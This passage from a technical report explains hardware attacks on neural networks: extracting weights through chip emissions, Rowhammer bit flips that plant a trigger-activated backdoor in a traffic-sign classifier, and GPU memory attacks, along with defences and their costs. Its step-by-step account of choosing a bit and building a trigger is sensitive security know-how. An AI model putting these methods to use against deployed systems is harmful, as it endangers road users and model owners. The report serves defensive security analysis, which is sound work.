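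For the three-input neuron described earlier, this attack would reveal that the neuron has three inputs and replaces negative sums with zero, but not the weights 0.75, −0.5 and 0.25, which are needed to calculate its output. A thief who has only the settings must still train the network with their own data and computing power. The settings are most valuable when a company has designed an unusual network, and less so for MobileNet V2, whose structure is already public.

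### Measuring individual weights on NVIDIA modules

BarraCUDA, an attack on NVIDIA's Jetson modules, does target the weights. Manufacturers use such modules in robots and other devices that have to run a network on board. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, exploited the fact that a processor cannot add up all of a neuron's products at once. It keeps a running sum s and adds one product, or a few, at a time:

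sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous sum, the weight wⱼ is the only unknown in the new sum. For each plausible value of wⱼ, the attacker calculates how many bits would change when the processor stores the new sum, then checks which prediction best fits the recorded emissions.

Suppose the processor starts from zero and the secret weight is 3. If the input is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits change. The table compares three candidate weights with four made-up measurements.

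| Input | Measured signal | Bits that change if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with the signal | | 0.98 | −0.13 | 0.25 |

The candidate 3 fits best. The attacker can now calculate the running sum after the first product and search for the second weight in the same way. On a real graphics processor, many other calculations run at the same time and nearly drown out the signal, so the attacker needs far more than four measurements.

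Horvath and colleagues attacked the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image network, on two modules:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
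| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Extracting the 33 million weights of openpilot's standard model at six minutes each would take about 375 years on one graphics card, or four and a half months on a thousand. This estimate assumes that later layers are no harder to attack than early ones. BarraCUDA describes a full extraction as beyond the research team's means but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

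Later work makes that look optimistic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the BarraCUDA researchers, points out that the earlier experiments used networks with random weights, not trained ones, and that the attack used the correct values of the preceding weights when searching for each weight. A real thief would have only their own estimates of those values, including any errors.

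The team simulated the attack with noise matched to the BarraCUDA measurements. Under the original, favourable conditions, the simulated attacker recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. When the network was trained and the attacker had no help with earlier weights, the figures fell to 33.9% and 1.74%, even with more than 12 million measurements. This is partly because data becomes less varied as it passes through the layers of a trained network, and the attacker needs varied inputs to tell candidate weights apart.

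Qaiss and colleagues know of no one who has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic size from an edge device. But Mohammadi and colleagues credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full models from AI accelerators, so whether the first claim holds depends partly on which networks count as realistic.

Measurement techniques are improving. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano. They attacked the module's tensor cores, the specialised matrix-multiplication circuits that most large networks now use. Because a network applies the same weight to many parts of an image, the team could combine several signals from one recording, which cut the number of measurements for one weight to about 10,000. They also detected emissions through glass, one metre from a desktop graphics card running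 a small language model, but they describe this as a proof of concept. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering every bit of a 32-bit weight, but for only one weight.

### How good the copy has to be

A thief may copy the model to sell it or to search it for weaknesses. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes both dangers to companies that supply perception systems for vehicles.

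Neither purpose requires an exact copy, and exact weights are extremely hard to recover. Suppose that a running sum in the 16-bit format has reached 8. The format's values just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so the processor rounds each result to the nearest one. If the next input is 0.8, a weight of 0.75 and its closest neighbour, 0.7505, both bring the stored sum to about 8.602. The attacker cannot use this sum to tell which weight is correct, but for the same reason a copy with the wrong one often behaves just like the original.

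In simulations without any noise, Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight of a small image network exactly, even with 150,000 measurements. A copy that classified images as accurately as the original took only 5,000. The number rose steeply with depth:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free measurements for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
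| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Even a little noise could multiply these numbers by a hundred.

In this test, equal accuracy means that the copy sorts small pictures into ten categories as well as the original does. Someone selling a copied driving model would also need it to handle rare situations on the road, and average accuracy is weak evidence that it can.

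An attacker can find images that fool the original model without recovering all of its layers. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. When they had recovered more layers, they needed less training data, and images designed to fool the copy also fooled the original more often. Planning a bit flip, as in OneFlip, is probably more demanding, since the attacker has to know the value of a particular stored weight. A copy with small errors in the last digits might be good enough for this, but a retrained layer would not be.

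A thief sometimes needs to copy only a fraction of a model's weights. Companies often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. As Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken*, only the additional weights are then secret.

### Captured drones and lost robots

All the hardware experiments on Google's chip and the Jetson modules used development boards, not captured drones or missing robots. The researchers could program the boards, choose or observe the inputs, and keep the boards running for days. Someone who captured a drone would first need its computer to work, and would then have to feed the network images in place of the camera's. Practising on identical hardware would be easier, because NVIDIA sells Jetson modules openly.

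A captor would have good reason to try reading the weights from the drone's storage and memory before buying a probe. On many edge devices, the general-purpose processor and the neural processor share memory. *Tessera* (2026) reports that a program with full administrator rights could read all the weights of three networks from the memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, a larger module in the same family. This yields an exact copy without any measurements. The captor would still have to obtain those rights, which secure boot and a locked-down operating system are meant to prevent.

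*Tessera* proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them only inside the neural processor, much as Tesla does. If a drone's maker does this and also protects the key, measuring emissions becomes one of the few ways left to copy the model.

### Defences on the device

The simplest protection is a metal shield. It weakens the signal that reaches a distant antenna, but a thief who has opened the case can usually remove it. NVIDIA responded to BarraCUDA by advising customers to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage.

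Shuffling makes the processor carry out its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker no longer knows which weight produced which part of the signal. In a filter with nine weights, a given weight would appear at the expected moment only one time in nine, making the correlation nine times weaker. An attack generally needs four times as many measurements when the correlation halves, so this one would need 81 times as many. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments might need only about nine times as many. Ten days of recording on the Jetson Nano would become between three months and just over two years.

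Masking hides the weight itself. The processor splits it into two random-looking parts, calculates with each part separately and combines the results. For example, the weight might be 96 and the input 3, in arithmetic that keeps only the last three digits. The processor could draw the random number 700 and use 396 as the other part, since the two add up to 1,096, which becomes 096. Multiplying each part by 3 gives 100 and 188, which add up to 288, the same as 3 × 96. With a new random number each time, neither part on its own reveals anything about the weight. Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications and a constant supply of random numbers. Steps such as replacing negative sums with zero need even more computation, because the processor cannot apply them to each part separately.

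Horvath and colleagues also suggest a lower-overhead defense for 16-bit networks: starting each running sum from the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With about 35,000 candidates for each, a six-minute search would take nearly five months. The defense does not work for the 8-bit networks in their experiments, which store the bias in a different format.

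Kurian and colleagues propose defending against TPUXtract, which detects the broad pattern of the layers, by inserting dummy operations at random points, reordering layers where possible, or running other tasks at the same time.

It is unclear how much these measures would slow down the AI in a car or drone. The BarraCUDA paper warns that masking and shuffling could be too slow for systems that have to react in real time, but neither it nor *TPUXtract* measured the slowdown from any defence. A vehicle that processes dozens of camera images a second has little time to do twice as many multiplications.

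A device can also erase its decryption key when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. Without the key it can no longer load the weights, so there is nothing left for a probe to measure. This uses no computing time while the vehicle drives. But the sensor needs power even when the device is off, a false alarm would disable the network, and a legitimate repair would require the maker to install a new key. The sensor would also not detect an antenna outside the case.

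### Theft from the developer's servers

None of these measures protects the original file on the company's own computers. To protect that file, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), by the US research institute RAND, proposes 262 security controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures for information systems, and designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

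The proposal is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. An engineer who can open the weight file for work does not need to break its encryption or measure a chip's emissions. Stopping that engineer from taking a copy requires controls within the company, such as limits on who may read the file, approval by a second person and records of every download. The catalogue that RAND started from covers access rights, staff screening and audit logs, which a carmaker cannot build into a chip.

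Stealing the model from a server would take far less effort. A 14-gigabyte file, the estimate given earlier for XPENG's in-car model, would cross an ordinary one-gigabit office network in about two minutes. The thief would have every weight exactly, including those in the deep layers that no simulated attack could recover at realistic noise levels. But securing the servers doesn't protect the copies in vehicles the manufacturer has already sold.

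## OneFlip: one changed bit that plants a backdoor in a traffic-sign model

Someone who has copied a model's weights, whether from a server or from a chip, can use them to plan a change to the same model running elsewhere. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Li, Meng and three colleagues from George Mason University in Virginia flipped a single bit, the smallest change possible, in an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories. After their attack, called OneFlip, the classifier worked almost exactly as before, except that it put nearly every picture carrying the researchers' trigger into the category they had chosen. One of the four networks they attacked recognises traffic signs, which is why much of the publicity for OneFlip concerned cars.

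### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A computer's working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and their charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes them leak faster. In normal use, the next refresh comes long before a bit changes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so many times between two refreshes that a vulnerable bit in a neighboring row flips. The program doesn't need permission to write to that neighboring row.

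The attack has become easier as manufacturers have packed the cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (2025) cites laboratory measurements in which the first flips appeared after a row was opened about 139,000 times in DDR3 memory, 10,000 times in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 times in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and embedded computers. Manufacturers built in a protection that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways of opening rows that it misses.

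Only a small fraction of memory cells flip, and each usually flips in only one direction. Their positions differ even between memory modules of the same model, but stay the same on any one module. An attacker therefore has to test the target computer's memory, then get the operating system to place the target weight on a suitable cell.

### Choosing the weight and building the trigger

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each category. Each neuron computes its category's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs (512 in the traffic-sign network), and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. OneFlip changes one of these weights and uses the trigger to raise the output that this weight multiplies.

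In Li and colleagues' example, the weight is 0.75 and the neuron feeding it normally outputs 0.1. Flipping the lowest exponent bit makes the weight 1.5. For an ordinary picture, this raises the neuron's contribution to the target category's score only from 0.075 to 0.15, which seldom matters beside the other 511 terms. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, so its contribution becomes 10 × 1.5 = 15, which is usually enough for the model to choose the target category.

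The flip is necessary because the same neuron feeds every category. The table adds a rival category, with a made-up weight of 0.8.

| Contribution to the score | Ordinary picture (neuron outputs 0.1) | Picture with trigger (neuron outputs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Target category, weight 0.75 | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| Target category after the flip, weight 1.5 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Rival category, weight 0.8 | 0.08 | 8 |

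Before the flip, the trigger helps the rival slightly more than the target. Afterwards it gives the target a lead of 7.

Earlier attacks often started from a fixed trigger and searched for bits that would make the network respond to it. Li and colleagues choose the bit first and then design a trigger to suit it. They blend a pattern into the picture, pixel by pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern

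The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. With m = 0.1, a pattern of brightness 1 changes a pixel's brightness from 0.6 to 0.64, which few people would notice. A computer adjusts the pattern and the m values until the chosen neuron responds strongly, with a penalty that keeps the sum of the m values low. A heavier penalty gives a fainter trigger and a weaker response. The trigger works on almost any picture, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new one for each sign.

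### Why a much larger weight would give the attack away

A weight of 10 and a neuron output of 1.5 would also contribute 15. An attacker would prefer this combination, since a larger weight favours only the target category and a weaker trigger would be harder to see. But a single flip cannot normally produce a weight of 10, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, while flipping any other exponent bit leaves the weight below 2.

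With the enormous weight, even an ordinary neuron output of 0.1 would add 2.5 × 10³⁷ to the target label's score. The network would then give that label to every picture in which the neuron responds at all, and the network's owner would soon notice.

Li and colleagues also tested values between these extremes by replacing last-layer weights one at a time with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 in a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. They raised the neuron's output to 2 to imitate a trigger. Many weights could be set as high as 30 and create a backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but noticeably fewer could at 40. A single flip only brings a weight to between 1 and 2, the bottom of this range, so the trigger has to make up the difference by raising the neuron's output.

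In the traffic-sign network, 1,618 of the 22,016 last-layer weights are suitable, meaning that flipping one bit could raise the weight above 1. Every category has at least 27 such weights. The starting value can be well below 0.75, as in an example that Li and colleagues published with their code, where a flip raises a weight from about 0.107 to 1.707. That network's accuracy fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, and it assigned every test picture containing the trigger to the target category.

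### Results on traffic signs

For the traffic-sign test, the team used a German collection of more than 50,000 sign pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 43 categories. They trained VGG-16, a common type of image network, which classified 90.85% of the test pictures correctly.

The simulated attacker had the network's exact weights and 1,024 ordinary pictures, but no access to the training. Software flipped each candidate bit in turn and rejected those that lowered accuracy on the attacker's pictures by more than 0.1%. It then built triggers and kept only the pairs of weight and trigger that succeeded on all the pictures. This preparation took about two hours on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor.

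The remaining pairs were then tested on the full test set. The table shows averages over all target categories, along with the results for the trigger alone and the flip alone.

| Pictures | Categories | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate | Trigger alone | Flip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% | 10.24% |
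| Traffic signs | 43 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% | 3.27% |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% | 1.27% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 1,000 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% | 0.11% |

The traffic-sign network lost the most accuracy, but its 0.16-point drop amounts to only about 19 more misread pictures in a test set of 12,000, of which the original network already misread about 1,100. Someone who watched only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect anything. Picking one of the 43 categories at random would hit the target 2.3% of the time, so neither the trigger nor the flip on its own does much better than chance.

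Li and colleagues also tried an attack that adds the same deceptive pattern to every picture and leaves the weights unchanged. It succeeded on 28.54% of the traffic signs. OneFlip's success rate was high even against an accurate classifier. A version of VGG-16 adapted to small pictures classified 96.09% of the signs correctly, and OneFlip succeeded against it 99.98% of the time.

The 99.35% figure is an average over pairs that had already worked on the attacker's own pictures. A real attacker with the weights could make the same selection, so the figure is a fair measure of a well-prepared attack, but it does not measure how often an arbitrary flip creates a backdoor. The pictures used for selection and testing also overlapped, at least for CIFAR-10, where the attacker's pictures came from the test set. They made up only about a tenth of that set, too few to explain a success rate of 99.96%.

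### How many bits earlier attacks needed

Attacks before OneFlip could also plant backdoors by flipping bits, but they needed many flips. Li and colleagues ran three earlier methods on the traffic-sign network for comparison.

| Attack | Bits flipped, on average | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, adapted to 32-bit weights | 2,116 | 95.43% | 4.79 |
| TBA, adapted to 32-bit weights | 5,723 | Aims at one picture only | 2.49 |
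| DeepVenom | 32 | 97.33% | Not comparable |
| OneFlip | 1 | 99.35% | 0.16 |

The comparison in the first two rows favors OneFlip, because TBT and TBA were built for 8-bit weights and here had to search a format they were not designed for. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an 8-bit network, TBT needs 84 flips and another method, ProFlip, needs 12. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (Wang et al., 2025) used 50 flips to plant backdoors in vision transformers (a newer kind of image network) that had shortened weights.

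TBA in its original form needs only one bit flip, but *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need*, which introduced it, assumes an attacker who takes part in training and prepares a model that is unusually easy to corrupt with a bit flip. The flip makes the model misclassify one particular picture, whereas a OneFlip trigger works on pictures the attacker has never seen. DeepVenom also acts during training, while the owner is adapting the model to new data.

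### What happened on real memory

The number of flips matters because each one needs its own flippable memory cell. Li and colleagues examined two desktop computers, one with Samsung DDR3 memory and one with Hynix DDR4, and found 22,918 flippable cells across the two. About half of these flipped from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip requires. The same cells flipped again after the computers restarted.

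A rough calculation shows how much a single flip helps. The operating system hands out memory in pages of 32,768 bits. An attacker may be able to influence which physical page holds a weight, but the weight keeps its position within the page. Suppose that each computer had about 5,830 cells that flip from 0 to 1, spread at random over the positions in a page. The chance that at least one of them matches a given bit is then:

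1 − (1 − 1/32,768)⁵⁸³⁰ ≈ 0.16

An attack that needs 12 particular bits, all in different pages, would find matching cells for all of them about once in three billion tries. OneFlip needs a match for only one of its candidate bits. With 27 candidates, the chance of at least one match is about 99%, but the checks for accuracy and success will have removed some candidates, so the actual chance is lower.

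The team reports flipping the bit with Rowhammer on both types of memory, but does not give a separate success rate for this step or say how long it took. Their released code covers only the preparation and changes the bit in software, so others can use it to check what a flip does to a network but not how reliably Rowhammer produces that flip.

Roy and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston repeated OneFlip on three DDR4 modules and found that hammering often flipped other bits as well. These extra flips can land in the sign or exponent of a weight. Their VGG-16 network classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.34% accuracy before the attack.

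| Memory module | Pages with flippable cells | Accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

The backdoor is no longer hidden in a classifier that loses 18 to 41 points of accuracy. A smaller network, ResNet-20, did well on the SK Hynix module but fell to 64.2% accuracy on the Samsung one. Roy and colleagues are promoting a rival attack, ROBBIN, which accounts for the extra flips when choosing where to put the weights, and they used the same hammering settings for both attacks. An attacker who looked for pages with only one weak cell might do better with OneFlip than they did. Still, their results are the best evidence on how OneFlip behaves across modules, and they suggest that flipping only one bit is a best case.

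A defender can also use the map of weak cells. Roy and colleagues kept the weights out of every page where bits had flipped in testing. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy from 85% to 91% and cut ROBBIN's success rate from 90% to 49%, the rate its larger and more visible trigger achieved without any flip. But avoiding all such pages would have ruled out 7% of the SK Hynix module's memory and 61% of the Samsung module's. Error-correcting memory, which can repair a single flipped bit, also hinders the attacker, though most consumer computers lack it.

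### Retraining as a defence

OneFlip relies on the attacker knowing the model's exact weights, so the owner can try to make that knowledge out of date by training the model a little more. Li and colleagues tested this defense by giving each network five more passes through its training data. The attacker kept the old list of weights and triggers but could also try flipping other exponent bits in each listed weight.

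On the traffic-sign network, the mean success rate over all the pairs fell to about 5%, hardly more than the 4.57% that the trigger achieves alone. But the best pair still succeeded more than 99% of the time after each of the five passes, and Li and colleagues conclude that the threat remains.

The danger depends on whether the attacker can find that pair. If every attempt either succeeds almost completely or does no better than the trigger alone, a mean of 5.25% implies that about one attempt in 140 works. An attacker without the new weights would have to flip a bit, show the system a triggered picture, check the result and try again. That may be feasible against an online service that answers unlimited queries. In a car, each try would require putting a sign in front of the camera, and the failed flips would accumulate in memory until the computer reloaded the model. Retraining is therefore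 a better defence than the maximum of 99% suggests, as long as the new weights stay secret.

The retraining in this test was also mild. Its adjustments were a hundredth the size of those in the original training, which had run for 100 passes. The neuron's response to the trigger therefore changed very little, by at most 0.023 on average for traffic signs. If a carmaker trained a new model from scratch for its next update, the old triggers would probably stop working, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

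Retraining offers less protection against an attacker who only wants to ruin a model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked networks whose weights are stored with fewer bits. They reduced the networks' accuracy to the level of guessing, or close to it, without knowing any of the weights. The attack kept working while the owner continued to train the model. The attacker must still know the model's structure, and the damage is easy to notice because the attack ruins the model's accuracy instead of planting a backdoor.

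Scanning a finished model for backdoors doesn't help if the scan happens before the flip. Reloading the model from permanent storage removes the flip, because Rowhammer changes only the copy in working memory. Regular checks during operation could catch the flip if one runs before the attacker uses the trigger.

### SOLEFLIP and shortened weights

OneFlip works on 32-bit weights, which many vehicles don't use. Later in 2025, three members of the team, Li, Luo and Zeng, published SOLEFLIP in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*. This version works on quantized models, whose weights are short whole numbers. It had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0% in tests on everyday objects, photographed house numbers and ImageNet. They did not test it on traffic signs.

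An 8-bit format limits how large a weight can become, but a chosen flip can still make a small weight one of the largest in its layer. With a shared scale of 1/128, a stored value of 20 represents a weight of about 0.16. Changing its second-highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 64, which gives 84, or a weight of about 0.66. SOLEFLIP shows that 8-bit weights, though robust against random flips, are not robust against an attacker who can choose the bit.

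The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* lists the same numbers of flippable cells as the OneFlip paper, so the evidence from real memory apparently comes from the same two computers. The supplement also describes a test with Neural Cleanse, a program that tries to reconstruct hidden triggers. In the altered models, the trigger it reconstructed for the target category looked no different from those for the other categories.

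### From small pictures to a moving car

George Mason University (2025) opened its news release on OneFlip with a scenario in which an attacker makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so the car runs the stop sign and causes an accident. The experiments did not test this scenario and involved no car, driving simulator or camera.

The researchers added the triggers to picture files. On the road, an attacker would have to print the trigger and stick it to a sign, and the camera would see it from changing distances and angles and in changing light. A faint pattern tuned to individual pixels might not survive this. A bolder pattern could, and it would also activate the neuron more strongly, but someone might notice it. The computed trigger may also alter the background, which a sticker on the sign can't cover.

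Each test picture also showed a single sign, already cropped from its surroundings. A car has to find the sign in a much larger image and reads it many times as it approaches. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign until the vehicle has passed it. If such a system reads a stop sign correctly once, from too far away for the trigger to register, it may keep that reading. But it might also keep a false speed limit after a single mistake.

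Some driving networks have no sign categories to attack. openpilot's current network, for example, outputs a path and an acceleration, so an attacker would need a different target from the one OneFlip uses. The 16-bit format in which openpilot now stores its weights is less of an obstacle. Neither OneFlip nor SOLEFLIP was tested on it, but flipping one exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5 in that format too.

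The attacker's program must also run on the computer that holds the weights, which in a car usually means breaking into the driving computer first. Someone who gains full control of that computer has simpler options than Rowhammer, such as replacing the weight file or sending false steering commands. Rowhammer would be most useful to an attacker who controls only a program with few privileges, such as an entertainment app that shares memory chips with the driving software. Putting such apps and the driving software on separate memory chips would prevent this attack.

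Reloading the model erases the flip, so the attacker would have to repeat it. The stored file would look untouched to crash investigators, which lends some support to the university's claim that they would probably never find the cause.

### Whether the risk is low or high

In the paper, Li and colleagues write that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may find it hard to run a program on the same machine as the model. But Zeng, who led the work, later told SecurityWeek that the risk "is high if the attacker has moderate resources/knowledge".

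Both statements rest on the same two conditions, one of which is easier for an attacker to meet than the other. Zeng argued that companies such as Meta and Google often publish or sell their models, so anyone who wants the weights can get them. For the second condition, he cited shared cloud servers and browsers. His warning is plausible for a published model on shared hardware, although the extra flips that Roy and colleagues measured would make the attack less reliable than he implied.

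None of his examples is a car. Openly available driving models such as openpilot satisfy the first condition, but a closed driving computer does not satisfy the second until someone has broken into it. For vehicles, the evidence better supports the paper's more cautious assessment.

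## GPUHammer: bit flips in the memory of graphics processors

The attack in *OneFlip* flipped bits in the working memory of ordinary desktop computers. Most large models, however, run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a graphics card keeps the weights in its own memory chips. *GPUHammer*, by three researchers at the University of Toronto, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on such a card. A single flipped bit made an image classifier no better than guessing.

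### Why graphics memory needed its own tests

Most graphics cards use GDDR, a type of memory designed to move large amounts of data quickly. Some data-centre GPUs use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. Researchers had spent years testing Rowhammer on ordinary memory, but it remained unclear whether either type was vulnerable.

A Rowhammer attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA does not reveal this even to a computer's administrator. The Toronto team inferred it from small differences in access time. GPUs also take about 300 nanoseconds to reach their memory, four to five times as long as general-purpose processors (CPUs). The attacker has less time to flip a bit before a refresh, because the memory on the tested card refreshed every row within 22 milliseconds, compared with 32 to 64 in ordinary memory.

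No bit flipped until the attacker had opened a single row about 12,300 times between refreshes. A simple program managed about 100,000 openings in that time, enough to reach the threshold on eight rows:

100,000 / 12,300 ≈ 8

This was too few, because an attacker must keep many rows busy at once to get past the memory's built-in protection. GPUs are good at running many threads in parallel, and doing so raised the total to about 500,000 openings, enough for 40 rows.

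Researchers can swap ordinary memory modules in and out of a test computer, but manufacturers solder GPU memory to the card. On the GPUHammer website, the team gives this as the reason it tested so few cards.

### Five image models reduced to guessing

GPUHammer flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The test covered four banks, which are sections of a memory chip with their own rows. The card has about 384 banks, so it may contain several hundred flippable bits.

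The researchers then attacked five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used 16-bit weights and four cells that flip from 0 to 1. For each cell, they made 50 attempts, shifting the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst damage. Two of the cells always lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight:

| Network | Accuracy before | After a flip in the first cell | After a flip in the second cell |
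|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and flips there lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. None of the eight flips lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little damage to models in that format.

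Unlike OneFlip, this attack did not require the attacker to know the weights. With one of the two harmful cells, eight random attempts were enough to reduce the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. But any accuracy test would reveal this sabotage, unlike a hidden backdoor.

### What the attacker and the victim shared

The attacker ran a program on the same GPU as the victim's model, with no special privileges. Some cloud systems allow this by dividing a GPU's time among customers, by default in slices of a quarter of a second. Each customer's data can stay in memory while another's program runs. The attacker looked for weak cells in their own share of memory, then released the piece that contained one. A widely used memory manager immediately gave that piece to the victim's model.

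Two NVIDIA features prevent this kind of sharing. One divides the card's memory so that no two customers have data in the same bank, and the other reserves the whole card for one customer. The attack also required memory error correction (ECC) to be off, which is the default on cards like the A6000.

### How error-correcting memory repairs one flip and misses three

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC. The company cautioned that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (The Hacker News, 2025).

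ECC stores extra bits that depend on the data. In a small version, the memory stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. To store the data 1011, the memory writes 0110011 and then 0 for the eighth bit. When it reads the bits back, it counts the ones again. If one bit has flipped, the total is odd, and the numbers of the groups with an odd count of ones add up to the position of the flipped bit.

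| Bits that flip | What the memory reads | Odd groups | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 0 | None | Even | Accepts the data |
| 6 | 0110001 0 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Repairs position 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 and 6 | 0100001 0 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100000 0 | 2 | Odd | "Repairs" position 2, which was correct |

In the last row, the memory changes a fourth bit, returns the data 0000 instead of 1011, and records a successful repair.

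Error-correcting codes that cover larger blocks of data need proportionally fewer check bits. NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. On the A6000, the Toronto team found that ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes.

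That slowdown could matter in a vehicle. If a driving model needs 46 of the 50 milliseconds between camera images, a 10% slowdown would raise its processing time to 50.6 milliseconds, so it would not finish before the next image arrives.

### From damaged models to control of the computer

In April 2026, three teams working independently announced stronger attacks on NVIDIA cards, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. The attacks target the GPU's page tables, which record which physical memory each program may use. A bit flip in the right entry can give a program access to the page tables themselves. The program can then rewrite them to read or change anything in the GPU's memory and, in some cases, the CPU's memory.

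An attacker with this access could copy a model's weights exactly or overwrite any of them with a chosen value. Rowhammer would then enable theft as well as tampering, and tampering would no longer require useful weights to be stored in the weak cells.

Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) explains that two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and most computers ship with it disabled. The third attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), also came from Toronto, and according to Xakep it works with the IOMMU on because it exploits errors in NVIDIA's driver.

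ECC stopped all three attacks, according to Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, the Toronto group's next paper. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, had reported that ECC could only slow such attacks. GPUThor was the first attack to defeat it on an NVIDIA GPU. It opens the rows next to the target much more often than earlier attacks did and causes far more flips:

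| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | First flips on a graphics card |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Many more flips, and control with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the computer with ECC on |

With ECC off, taking over a computer with an A6000 took 1.1 minutes, down from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method of flipping bits.

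### Why more flips defeat error correction

ECC fails when two or more flips land in the same 16-byte group. If n flips fall at random among g groups, the expected number of pairs that share a group is:

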